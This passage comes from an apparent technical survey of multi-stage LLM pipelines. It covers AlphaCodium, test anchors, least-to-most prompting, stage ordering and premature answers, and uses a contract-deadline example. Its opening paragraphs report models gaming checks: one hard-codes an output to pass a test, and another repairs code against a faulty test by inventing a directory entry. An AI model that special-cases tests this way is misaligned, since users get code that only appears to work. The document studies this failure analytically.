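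The pipeline never had to decide whether the test was wrong. But an anchor can block a repair only if the repair changes that anchor's result. If the model had added a special rule to print 48 for that one grid, both anchors would still have passed. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports such a case under a similar rule, which accepts a repair if it fixes a failed test without breaking a passed one. A generated test wrongly required a directory listing to include the directory's own name, and the model repaired the program by adding a made-up entry. Of 291 repairs the rule accepted, 11 (3.8%) made the code worse.

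A faulty test can also become an anchor if the program contains the same mistake, and it then blocks the correct repair. This can happen when one model writes both the code and the tests, because it may misread the problem in the same way twice. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment on 449 software-repair tasks. Among repairs that passed AI-generated tests, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (22%) and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o (33%) failed the withheld tests.

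### When a failed test points to the program

AlphaCodium's assumption that the program is at fault works better on hard problems than on easy ones. Let p be the share of programs that are wrong and q the share of generated tests that are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, and a program passes a test only when both are right, the probability that the program is wrong after a failure is

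p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q))

Suppose 10% of the tests are wrong. If 70% of the programs are also wrong, as on a hard contest problem, a failed test means the program is wrong 96% of the time. If only 10% of the programs are wrong, that drops to 53%, and almost half of the repairs would try to fix a correct program.

Experiments partly support this. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four models write ten tests per problem and repair their own programs against them, without public tests or anchors. On HumanEval, whose problems are easy, GPT-4o gave the right expected output for 90% of its tests, but all the outputs were right for only 59% of problems. Repair lowered its score from 92.1% to 89.0% when the feedback included the details of the failed test. On contest problems of medium difficulty, GPT-4o's score rose from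 33.1% to 41.1% when the feedback was only that its program had failed. The other three models gained nothing overall on the contest problems, so difficulty alone doesn't make generated tests useful.

These results also qualify an idea behind AlphaCodium, that writing a useful test is easier than writing a correct program. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's programs were right about as often as its individual tests. The idea is plausible for the telephone poles problem, though, because a person can work out a small grid by hand without finding a fast method.

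### Results in 2024

Ridnik and colleagues compared AlphaCodium with a single, carefully designed direct prompt. They measured pass@5, the share of problems solved by at least one of five submitted solutions. DeepSeek-33B is an open model for programming.

| Model | Problems | Direct prompt | AlphaCodium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Validation | 19% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | Test | 12% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | Validation | 15% | 25% |
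| GPT-3.5 | Test | 8% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-33B | Validation | 7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-33B | Test | 12% | 24% |

The validation set has 107 problems according to the paper (117 according to the published code), and the test set has 165. GPT-4 solved about 48 of the test problems with AlphaCodium, up from about 20, a difference too large to be due to chance. For GPT-4, the test results are also more reliable than the validation results, because the test problems appeared after its training data ended. The models have long been superseded, so the scores are now of historical interest.

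All the scores depend on the private tests, which a wrong program can pass, so weak tests may have raised the scores of both methods. *ARIADNE* (2026), a paper on a later contest system, notes that CodeContests+, a newer version of the collection, replaced the tests with stronger ones to reduce these false passes.

AlphaCode, an earlier system from DeepMind, solved 28% of the test problems by generating 100,000 programs for each and submitting ten. Ridnik and colleagues put this at a million model calls per problem, four orders of magnitude more than AlphaCodium's hundred or so. But they assume one call per program, so the correct figure is 100,000 calls, three orders of magnitude more.

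The AlphaCodium paper also reports that, during repairs, it did not help to show the model the last 50 lines the program had executed, its previous failed programs, or the most recent change to the code. Elaborate single prompts did not improve the results either, nor did a chain of prompts that did not repeatedly run and fix the code. So in these trials, splitting the work into stages was not enough without a way to run the result.

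Extra reasoning alone also did little for models of that period in another experiment. *CODESIM* (2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 12.1% of CodeContests problems in one attempt with a direct prompt, and 5.5% with a chain-of-thought prompt. With the direct prompt that Ridnik and colleagues used as AlphaCodium's baseline, GPT-4 needed five attempts to reach 12%. A different version of GPT-4 could explain the gap, but their prompt may also have been weak.

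### What could explain the gain

AlphaCodium makes 15 to 20 model calls per solution, or about 100 for a pass@5 submission, where direct prompting needs about five. Direct prompting also never runs the public tests. Ridnik and colleagues tested the parts of the pipeline only together, so the gain could come from the order of the stages, the delayed decisions, the extra calls, the public tests, or any mixture of these.

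Extra attempts can produce a gain of this size without the preparatory stages. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 70B, an open model newer than GPT-4, write programs and revise them after failed public tests. It solved 27.5% of the test problems with three samples and one submission, and 50.3% with 100 samples and ten submissions. The model, the number of submissions and the method all differ from AlphaCodium's, so these results are weak evidence about which system is better. But they show that a result from 100 calls needs to be compared with something other than five direct attempts, and a later section discusses how to do that.

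Repairing a program isn't necessarily a better use of model calls than starting again. When Gehring and colleagues gave GPT-4o three attempts per problem, it solved 25.3% of the problems with independent attempts and 24.3% with revisions based on feedback. Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better with revisions, solving 27.4% compared with 26.2% for independent attempts.

Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024) came closest to an independent test of the preparatory stages in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*. They adapted several AlphaCodium prompts, including those for reflecting on the problem and explaining the public tests, and tried them in many combinations with other prompts. One reasoning step before the code usually brought most of the benefit. Adding a second lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score from 24.5% to 22.5%, with three samples and one submission.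 Some plans committed the model to a slow method it could not recover from, the kind of early commitment that AlphaCodium's ranking is meant to avoid.

The stronger models did best when they wrote a program immediately, without the preparation, and received a reasoning prompt only if the program failed the public tests. With at most three attempts, this raised GPT-4o's score from 27.6% to 31.5% and Llama 3.1 405B's from 32.9% to 40.1%, compared with independent attempts. Trying directly did no harm because the program was easy to check and discard. Zheng and colleagues also found that detailed debugging information helped no more than a plain list of failed tests, in line with Ridnik and colleagues' findings.

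Neither team changed the order of AlphaCodium's stages while keeping everything else the same, so the 2024 results can't show whether going from easy to hard is better than another order with the same stages and number of calls. Some of the order is unavoidable, since a pipeline can't repair code before writing it. But it could write the extra tests before or after proposing solutions, or reflect on the problem only after a failed attempt.

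These results give even less support to the claim that direct questions cause hallucinations. Ridnik and colleagues write that when they ask direct questions about complicated issues, "we consistently see hallucinations and wrong answers". This observation comes from long experience building the system, and it fits the snowballing experiments. But they did not count hallucinations under either method. Pass@5 measures whether a program works, and a working program can come with a false explanation.

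### Later results

CodiumAI, now called Qodo, has published higher scores for newer models. The product page Qodo's *AlphaCodium* gives these pass@5 figures:

| Model | Direct prompt | AlphaCodium |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 47% |
| OpenAI o1 | 55% | 78% |

The o1 result matters most because o1 gained 23 points even though it is already a reasoning model. But Qodo sells programming tools and was planning a commercial product based on this work. The page doesn't give the number of calls or say what each part of the pipeline contributed. Qodo's undated post *Unleashing System 2 Thinking?* says the team had access only to o1-preview and o1-mini, not the full o1.

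Independent reruns have produced conflicting results. *Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ran AlphaCodium with five newer models and measured pass@1, which allows each method one submission per problem. On the CodeContests test problems, AlphaCodium raised GPT-5.4 from 40.0% to 60.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 44.9% to 64.2%, and the other three models gained about as much. On two other collections, the gains ranged from 5 to 16 points. The baseline called the model only once, so AlphaCodium again used many more calls.

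*CP-Agent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaCodium's official prompts with three models and found no gain on 167 recent problems from the LiveCodeBench Pro collection. GPT-4o solved 5.4% with or without the pipeline, while Qwen3-235B fell from 26.9% to 25.8% and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 25.8% to 24.5%. On a second collection, ICPC-Eval, the same models gained between 2.5 and 6.8 points. That comparison was fairer to the baseline, which could also revise its program up to five times.

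Both teams that reran AlphaCodium were promoting their own pipelines, so they had little reason to get the best results from it. Li and colleagues still found large gains, which are more credible for that reason. The same incentive makes the other team's finding of no gain less credible. The reruns used different problems and models, and nobody has yet run both sets of problems under the same conditions. Li and colleagues also found that newer coding agents scored higher than AlphaCodium. A later section discusses whether capable models still need such a pipeline.

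Test anchors have some indirect support from a pipeline by Li and colleagues, which edits only the faulty part of a program and accepts an edit only if the program still passes every test it passed before. With GPT-5.4, the pipeline solved 82.4% of the CodeContests problems, compared with 75.8% when the model rewrote the whole program at each repair. The gain could come from the smaller edits, the acceptance rule or both.

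### Anchors for the contract question

The contract question has no public tests, but a program can check some intermediate results almost as easily. It can confirm that the quoted sentence about receipt appears on page 52, and that ninety days before 1 March is 1 December. The supplier's delivery record shows that the notice arrived on 3 December. Once these results have passed, a designer can treat them as anchors and reject any later revision of the answer that contradicts one of them. If a later stage changed the answer to yes by moving the deadline to 3 December, the date check would block the change.

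These anchors can't show that the sentence on page 52 applies to notices under clause 14. Running a contest program on an input with a known output helps check a similar question of interpretation, but the pipeline can't run a reading of a contract. It can borrow AlphaCodium's reflection, ranking and double validation, which have the least evidence behind them, but only a small part of the testing that probably produced much of the gain.

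## Splitting the task and ordering the stages

A designer can split a task by starting from the final question and asking what a careful person would need to know to answer it. The designer then asks what that person would need to know first, and repeats this until the remaining results come straight from a document or a record. Most of the order follows from which results depend on which others. Where those dependencies allow more than one order, the easier stage goes first.

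1. List the intermediate results that the answer depends on.
2. Write beside each one the other results it needs. If two results need each other, put them in one stage.
3. Estimate how difficult each result is for the model.
4. Among the results whose needs are already met, produce the easiest. Repeat until the final answer is done.

### Measuring difficulty

The most direct measure of difficulty is the model's success rate on a small sample. *R-HORIZON* (2025), a test of reasoning models on several problems at once, counts a problem as easy if a particular small model solves it more than half the time. *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a problem as hard if the model solves it in under half of 16 attempts. A designer could run each stage on 20 old contracts with known answers, supplying correct inputs so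 that errors from earlier stages don't affect the result. This gives only a rough estimate. If a stage succeeds on 16 of the 20 contracts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

Another measure is how easily a checker can catch an error. A program can confirm a date instantly, but judging an interpretation of a clause takes a person or another model call. A stage that is right 80% of the time and has a reliable checker may be safer than an unchecked stage that is right 90% of the time, because the pipeline can reject its bad results and try again.

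The designer can also ask how much the model must infer beyond the text. Copying out clause 14 requires almost no inference, but deciding whether the passage on page 52 applies to it requires a judgement about the whole contract. This measure needs no trials, so it suits a first draft.

A subtask can be easy by one measure and hard by another. Copying out the relevant passages takes little inference, and a program can check every quotation against the contract. But the program can't easily check that the model has found all the relevant passages, and a missing one can reverse the answer.

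### The contract question

Here are the results that the manager's question depends on, with invented success rates.

| Result | Needs | Right in 20 trials | Possible checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Passages on ending the contract, notices and fees | The contract | 17 | A program, for accuracy but not completeness |
| B. Dates of posting and receipt | The firm's records | 20 | The supplier's delivery record |
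| C. Last day for a notice to count | A | 19 | A date calculator |
| D. Possible starting points for the ninety days | A | 17 | A person or second model call |
| E. Starting point that the contract supports | A, D | 16 | The wording on page 52 |
| F. Whether the firm may leave without a fee | A, B, C, E | 20 | A program that compares two dates |

At first, only A and B are ready. B is easier, so it goes first, then A. That makes C and D ready. Their scores are too close to rank them, but a date calculator can check C, so C goes next, then D, E and F. F is as easy as B but goes last because it depends on almost all the others.

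Six results can be ordered in 720 ways, but the dependencies allow only 15. Difficulty determines only two choices here, B before A and C before D. The five-stage pipeline described at the start uses another permitted order, finding the passages first and then collecting all the dates in one stage. This does no harm because nothing before F needs B.

If the errors are independent, the chance that all six results are right is the product of their success rates: 0.85 × 1 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 1, or about 55%. This is probably optimistic. *R-HORIZON* uses the same calculation to predict accuracy on chains of mathematics problems in which each problem needs the previous answer, and models fell well short of the prediction. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from a 2025 American school competition (AIME), which predicts about 51% for chains of five, but it solved 24.6% of those chains.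 But the model had to work through the whole chain in one reply, while a pipeline can check each result before starting the next.

### When an early result helps

An early result can narrow the search for a later one. Once A is done, the model compares readings against three passages instead of 60 pages. An early result can also serve as a check on later ones, as the 1 December deadline does when the pipeline treats it as fixed.

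An irrelevant result does neither, even if it was easy to get, and it can do harm. When Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) added irrelevant rules to logic puzzles in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, both models they tested this way became less accurate. The supplier's postal address is easy to extract, but no row of the table uses it, so the pipeline should leave it out.

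The worst case is a wrong result that later stages rely on, such as a version of A that lacks page 52. The narrower search then excludes the evidence that would have corrected the answer. Later stages don't detect the error because they save effort by not redoing earlier work.

### Least-to-most prompting

The best-known early version of this approach is least-to-most prompting, which Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The model first splits the problem into simpler subproblems, guided by a few examples. It then solves them in order, ending with the original problem, and the program adds each answer to the prompt for the next one.

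One task was to join the last letters of a list of words. For "think, machine, learning", the first phase produces the shorter list "think, machine" and then the full list. The model solves the shorter list to get "ke", then adds the "g" from "learning" to get "keg". With an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, it would solve the full list starting from the first word.

Zhou and colleagues also used SCAN, a set of commands to translate into actions ("look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK), and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model was code-davinci-002, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family.

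| Task | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| Last letters, 4 words | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| Last letters, 12 words | 31.8% | 74.0% |
| SCAN, commands with long outputs | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| GSM8K, two steps | 76.7% | 74.5% |
| GSM8K, five or more steps | 39.1% | 45.2% |

Splitting a task helps much more when the split is mechanical than when it takes thought, where the gains are small. On two-step problems, splitting made the results slightly worse. Zhou and colleagues found that when a person supplied the split, the model could solve almost all the GSM8K problems it had failed, so finding the right subproblems was harder than solving them. Examples of splitting also transferred badly. A prompt that showed how to split mathematics problems didn't help with a question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

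These results support splitting the task more than they support ordering the stages from easy to hard. In the last-letter task, the shorter list is easier, but its answer is also used to solve the longer list. Dependency and difficulty give the same order, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Training a model to split, and splitting only after a failure

Newer models don't necessarily split problems well either. When Liang and colleagues told models to list subproblems and solve them before the main problem, the average score on four sets of competition math problems fell from 5.6% to 0.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 42.7% to 40.2% for the stronger Qwen3-4B. They attribute the drop to developers training models to reason step by step rather than to divide a problem first.

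They then trained the models to split problems. For each problem, the model wrote four different splits and attempted eight solutions with each. A split earned a reward if it had at least three subproblems and led to at least one correct final answer, with an allowance for problems that the model couldn't solve with any split. Nobody checked the answers to the subproblems. Without the minimum of three, the model gradually stopped producing useful subproblems and went back to solving the problem directly.

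After training, Qwen3-4B scored 46.1%, which was 3.4 points above its original 42.7%. The same model scored 37.5% after similar training on ordinary chains of thought, so the 8.6-point lead is partly due to ordinary training lowering the score. With longer training on hard problems, the lead over ordinary training shrank to 1.4 points for a single attempt, but was 4.7 points when a problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded. Splitting a problem in different ways may lead the model to try different approaches, which is most useful when a checker can identify the successful one.

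A designer can also wait to split the task until a direct attempt has failed. In *AdaCoder*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tested four existing code-writing pipelines on six open models. MapCoder, which plans before it writes, solved an average of 39% more problems than a direct prompt but used about 23 times as many tokens. Two others, which divided the work among roles such as programmer and tester, solved 8% and 11% fewer problems than a direct prompt. One of them often produced faulty code that its later stages couldn't fix.

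AdaCoder first writes a program without a plan and runs it on the sample tests in the problem description. The model writes a plan only if the program fails, and the plan takes the error into account. AdaCoder solved 1.28 times as many problems as MapCoder, ran 16 times faster and used a twelfth of the tokens. Zheng and colleagues also found that strong models did best when they tried first and reasoned after a failure.

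The method works only if failures can be detected. The manager's question comes with no sample tests, so a wrong "yes" would look like a success and the pipeline would never reach the planning stage. If a designer tries a direct answer first, they should leave it out of the later stages' input, because those stages may otherwise produce arguments for it.

### Experiments on order

Experiments on order have varied three things: the order of the material a model reads, the order of the lines in reasoning it has already finished, and the order in which it produces results. Arranging the stages of a pipeline means choosing the third, for which there is the least evidence.

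The order in which a model reads information can greatly affect its accuracy. Chen, Chi and colleagues gave models logic puzzles made of rules such as "If A then B" and changed only the order of the rules. On puzzles that needed twelve rules, GPT-4-turbo was right 96.5% of the time when the rules followed the order of the proof, and 76.0% to 84.5% of the time in other orders. Google's PaLM 2-L fell from 88.0% to 57.5% when the order was reversed, and the share of its answers that failed because it invented a fact rose from 8.5% to 30.0%. The models tended to apply the rules in the order given, and if the next rule didn't apply yet, they sometimes made up the fact it needed.

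On reordered school mathematics problems, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. This drop overstates the usual effect, because the researchers looked for orders that made a model fail. These models are old, but the weakness persists in newer ones. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) varied the position of items with different labels in the input, and every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 points between the best and worst orders. *Context Convergence Improves Answering Inferential Questions* (2026) reports that accuracy was generally higher when the sentences that best narrowed down the answer came first. Within a single prompt, a designer should put the passages in the order the reasoning uses them: clause 14, then page 52, then clause 15.

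The order of the lines in finished reasoning seems to matter much less. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the lines of three models' written reasoning and had each model answer immediately from its own shuffled text. On competition mathematics, no model lost more than 0.4 points. The abstract extends this finding to all three subjects tested, but the paper's figures for programming show losses of 2.5, 6.9 and 9.6 points.

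A finished chain usually contains the answer, so the model may only have had to find it. When Chen, Liao and colleagues hid the answer wherever it appeared in the chain, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. Shuffling the lines as well lowered it to 71.3%, so order mattered little even then. But the model had written the lines in their original order, each with the earlier ones in its context. Shuffling them afterwards can't show what would have happened if the model had attempted the last step first, and the researchers limit their conclusion to extracting answers. The logic puzzles don't test this either, since the models could still derive their results in any order.

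Three experiments come closer by putting several problems in one prompt and varying their order. In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) found that models did better with the easy problems first, because they spent too long on a hard problem when one came first. In *R-HORIZON*, however, the stronger models seem to have gained from getting hard problems early, while they still had plenty of room to reason. The 7-billion-parameter model showed no significant benefit.

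*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng et al., 2026) tested models on exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a fixed token limit for each exam. When all questions were worth the same, five open models averaged 22.0% with the easy questions first and 23.2% with the hard ones first, a negligible difference. When easy questions were worth more, two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 11 to 22 points lower with the hard ones first, because they used up their tokens on questions worth little.

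The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given, even when told to plan how to spend their tokens, so the designer can't rely on a model to find a better order. With 20 questions in one prompt, all seven models scored lower than when each question had its own call and an equal share of the tokens, by 5.0 points on average. With five questions, the single prompt scored 2.6 points higher. The 20-question result favours separate calls for long lists of subtasks. The three experiments can show only a limited amount about pipelines, because a hard stage with its own call doesn't use up the next stage's tokens.

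The clearest effects of production order appear in masked diffusion models, which start with blanks and can fill them in any order instead of writing from left to right. In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) raised such models' accuracy on Sudoku from under 7% to about 90% by choosing at each step which cell to fill next. In *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026), a small network learned the order. Its order beat all the others tested, including one based on how people solve Sudoku, and in the puzzle examined it went from easy cells to hard ones.

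This supports doing easy work first when each result constrains the others. But a Sudoku cell often becomes easy because its neighbours are full, so ordering by difficulty and ordering by dependency again give similar sequences. Filling in a cell is also a much smaller task than a pipeline stage such as reading a contract.

None of these experiments measures how the number of errors changes when two stages that can run in either order are swapped, with the pipeline's stages and number of calls held fixed. For such stages, cost may be a better guide than difficulty. If a detected failure ends the run, the order with the lowest average cost starts with the stage that has the lowest ratio of cost to probability of failure. Suppose looking up the delivery record costs 1 cent and the record is missing in 10% of cases, while searching the contract costs 20 cents and fails in 15%. The ratios are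 1/0.10 = 10 and 20/0.15 ≈ 133, so the pipeline should look up the record first. The rule can also put a hard stage first if it is cheap and likely to fail.

### Bad splits

A split can leave out a subtask. If the designer of the contract pipeline never asks when a notice takes effect, the answer will be wrong even if every other stage succeeds. In *Lifecycle-Aware code generation*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested removing stages from a pipeline that turns a request into requirements, then a state machine (a list of the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it between them), then an outline in plain steps, and finally code. Each intermediate stage improved the code, and the state machine improved it most. They had trained their models on these stages, so other models may benefit less. A designer can run the same test by removing one stage at a time. Giving a person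 only the intermediate results and asking whether the answer follows from them can help find a stage that was never included.

A stage can also be too small, meaning that a competent person couldn't answer its question from its input. Suppose a stage receives only the sentence "It takes effect when it reaches the other party" and has to decide whether this applies to clause 14. The model has to guess what "it" is. Every extra stage also adds a chance of error. In the last-letter task, the model split the lists perfectly but got 26% of the twelve-word lists wrong, mostly by dropping or adding a letter while joining. An error rate of under 3% at each join is enough to produce that. Some pipelines do split work into single steps, but they rely on voting, covered in a later section, to catch the errors.

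The third kind of bad split loses a constraint between stages. Least-to-most prompting failed on only 13 SCAN commands, and in seven of them the model treated "after" as "and". In one, it translated "run opposite left thrice" and "run around left twice" correctly but put them in the wrong order, because neither half contained the word "after". The contract pipeline could similarly lose the words "without penalty". If the last stage receives only "May this firm end its supply contract on 1 March?", the model can correctly answer yes, since clause 15 lets the firm leave on short notice for a fee. The simplest protection is to copy the manager's question, word for word, into the prompt of every stage that interprets the contract or writes the answer.

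## Wording the questions and choosing when to ask for the answer

After ordering the stages, the designer has to write a prompt for each and decide when the model may answer the manager's question. If a prompt asks for the answer too soon, or in a form that puts the answer first, the model can commit to an answer before it has used the evidence.

### The same evidence with the question first or last

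The clearest measurements come from medicine. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a collection called MINT by using a model to cut 1,035 written cases into short pieces, such as the patient's age, main symptom or laboratory results. A case has about nine pieces on average, and each of the 11 models tested received one piece per turn.

In the question-first version, the diagnostic question and its answer options came before the evidence. At every turn the model could wait, answer, or change an earlier answer, with instructions to wait if the information was insufficient. In the question-last version, the same pieces came in the same order, but the question and options appeared only in the final turn. Neither version let the model write an explanation. To check whether splitting the cases lost information, Fang and colleagues also put all the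 pieces of a case into a single prompt. Average accuracy was within a point of accuracy on the original text, so little information was lost.

These are the results for seven of the models on 600 cases from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Med42 and MedGemma are models adapted for medicine. The accuracy figures leave out cases in which the model never answered.

| Model | Question first: first answer right | Question first: last answer right | Question first: never answered | Question last: answer right |
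|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 93.6% | 1.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 93.2% | 21.7% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.4% | 88.8% | 0.2% | 86.0% |
| Med42-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 73.1% | 76.4% | 50.3% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.2% | 29.8% | 27.2% | 50.2% |

Fang and colleagues emphasise the gap between the first answer in the question-first version and the question-last answer, which reached 62.6 points for one model on one set of cases. A large gap is to be expected, because the model gives the first answer after reading only part of the evidence and the question-last answer after reading all of it. Comparing the last answer in the question-first version with the question-last answer is fairer, because the model has read the same material before giving each.

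On that comparison, GPT-5-mini's final score was almost the same when it was asked early (94.8% against 95.0%). Its early answers would have done harm only if a program had acted on them before the remaining evidence arrived. Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, ended at 29.8% against 50.2%, so asking early hurt it even after it had read the whole case. Med42-70B also ended about 11 points lower when the question came first, so size alone doesn't prevent the problem.

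Unanswered cases change the comparison for two models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to do slightly better with the question first, but it was still waiting at the end of 21.7% of those cases, compared with 2.0% when the question came last. If missing answers count as wrong, Claude scores about 73% with the question first and 89% with it last, while MedGemma-27B scores 38% and 75%. So asking early can make a model answer too soon, but it can also leave a cautious model waiting after all the information has arrived.

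### How early the models answered, and how often they recovered

More than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns. In cases with nine turns, Claude gave its first answer at turn 6.5 on average, GPT-5-mini at turn 3.7 and Med42-70B at turn 1. Med42-70B chose a diagnosis in 99.9% of cases after seeing only the question and the options, with no facts about the patient. GPT-5-mini did this in 5.9% of cases and Claude in 3.7%. All had the same instruction to wait, so a designer can't assume that such an instruction works without testing it on the model in use.

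Strong models usually changed their answers for the better. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini changed a wrong first answer to a right final one in 20.0% of cases, and a right one to a wrong one in 1.7%. Qwen2.5-3B went from wrong to right in 9.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 16.0%. MedGemma-1.5-4B changed its answer in only 8.4% of cases, and its final accuracy was 32.4%, compared with 57.0% when the question came last.

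Fang and colleagues call these changes self-correction, but every turn added new evidence, so the models may have been responding to that evidence without detecting any mistake. A pipeline stage that rereads the same three passages may not recover from errors as often.

The exam format also limits what MINT can show. The cases are multiple-choice questions split into turns, whereas a doctor examining a patient would always know that the aim was a diagnosis. Fang and colleagues describe withholding the question as a way to analyse the models, not as a realistic clinical procedure. Withholding it is easy in a pipeline, because the program decides what each call contains.

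### Striking evidence that arrives early

Some pieces of evidence prompt an answer more than others. In ten-turn versions of MedQA cases, Fang and colleagues moved the laboratory results to turn 2, turn 5 or turn 10. GPT-5-mini answered immediately in 75.0% of cases when the results came at turn 2, 13.9% at turn 5 and 8.3% at turn 10.

Part of that decline is automatic, because GPT-5-mini had usually given its first answer before turn 5. The sample also seems small, since the three percentages correspond exactly to 27, 5 and 3 cases out of 36. Still, 27 of 36 is a strong reaction to one piece of evidence so early in a case.

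The paper's abstract goes further and recommends keeping such evidence until later, to prevent an accuracy drop of up to 23.3%. The detailed results don't support this. GPT-5-mini's first answers were right 76.8% of the time with the laboratory results early, 77.6% with them in the middle and 77.1% with them late. Claude's first answers were slightly worse with the laboratory results late (69.1%) than early (71.5%). The 23.3 figure matches the gap, when the laboratory results came late, between Claude's question-last score and its first-answer score, so it measures the effect of the question's timing.

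The pipeline therefore doesn't need to hide clause 14 of the contract from the model until the end. The clause looks decisive, so a model that reads it before page 52 may answer "yes" too early, but the pipeline can address this by asking for the verdict later.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

Similar losses appear outside medicine. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, querying a database and solving school mathematics problems. The first piece of each instruction stated the overall goal, and a model playing the user revealed at most one more piece per turn.

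One of the mathematics problems begins, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later turns add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will give three hours. The right answer is five hours, because eight of every 20 snowballs melt.

When 15 models received an instruction in pieces over several prompts, their scores were on average 39% lower, in relative terms, than with the complete instruction. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. When the models received the same pieces as a list in one prompt, they kept 95% of their original score, so rewording the instruction caused little of the loss.

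On the code and mathematics tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 out of 100, while those with a first attempt in the last fifth scored 64.4. This is a correlation, and the problems that models answer early may differ from the rest. The measure may also be flawed, because a conversation stopped as soon as the model answered correctly. If the researchers counted progress in turns actually taken, every correct first attempt would fall in the last fifth.

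Another of their tests, on four of the tasks and two models, is more useful for a pipeline because it separates the evidence from the conversation in which it appeared.

| What the model had read when it gave its final answer | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The pieces, one per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| The pieces, one per turn, then all of them again in a last turn | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| All the pieces in one new prompt | 90.9 | 84.4 |

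The last two rows contain the same list of facts and differ only in whether the earlier conversation, with the model's own attempts, is still in the context. With it there, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower. The longer context alone could explain some of this drop, but Laban and Hayashi also found signs that models patch their old answers. Correct programs reached through a piecemeal conversation were 27% longer on average than those written from the complete instruction. A pipeline can avoid this drop by asking for the verdict in a new call that contains the findings and none of the earlier attempts.

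### Is the early answer really the mistake?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that these models behave sensibly. Training rewards helpful replies and discourages evasive ones, so a model given part of a request makes a reasonable guess about the rest. The simulated user never objects to a wrong guess, so the model proceeds as if the guess had been approved. They attribute the problem to the communication between user and model, and argue that a more capable model wouldn't remove it.

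They repeated the experiment with the pieces in a logical order, since Laban and Hayashi had shuffled them. GPT-5.2's average score over four tasks still fell from 91.1% to 48.5%. (The paper prints 92.7% for the first figure, but its four task scores average 91.1%.) They then added a mediator, a separate model call that rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request and sends only that to the answering model. This raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6% and that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking from 60.8% to 81.9%.

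The objection about the user is fair, since a real customer who wanted the melting included would probably complain on hearing "three hours". Laban and Hayashi expect real conversations to go worse than their simulated ones, which always ended with enough information to solve the task, but neither team tested real users. A pipeline is closer to the simulation than a real conversation is, because its program passes results from call to call and doesn't flag a wrong assumption unless the designer has built in a checker.

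The rest of the argument is weaker. Liu and colleagues say the context lacks the information needed to identify the user's intention. This is true in the early turns, but by the last turn the model has all of it, and the same information in a new prompt is enough for a good answer. A tendency to appear helpful can't be the whole explanation either, because the models in MINT were explicitly allowed to wait and many answered anyway.

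The mediator's success fits both accounts, because the mediator makes the request clearer and also removes the earlier answers from the context. One of the rules that the system wrote for it was to use only details from the user and ignore the AI's responses. The mediator raised GPT-4o-mini from 53.6% to 73.9%, while an ordinary summary of the conversation raised it only to 54.7%. The last stage of a pipeline should therefore receive a complete restatement of the question and the findings rather than a summary of the discussion so far.

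### Formats that put the answer first

An output format can force the model to give its verdict too early, even when the prompt contains all the evidence. Many programs ask for JSON, a text format made of named fields, so that they can read the reply automatically. The model writes the fields in order, so placing a "verdict" field before "reasons" makes snowballing more likely. Asking for the conclusion first, as is common in business writing, has the same effect.

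*Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy drops when a model answers before reasoning, using 1,000 artificial problems. Each problem required the model to find three or four numbers hidden in a passage of about 1,000 tokens, in sentences such as "The secret key X is 7", and compute a formula such as (X + Y) × Z. On the same problems, Qwen2.5-7B got 91.8% right when it wrote its reasoning first and 29.4% when it wrote its answer first.

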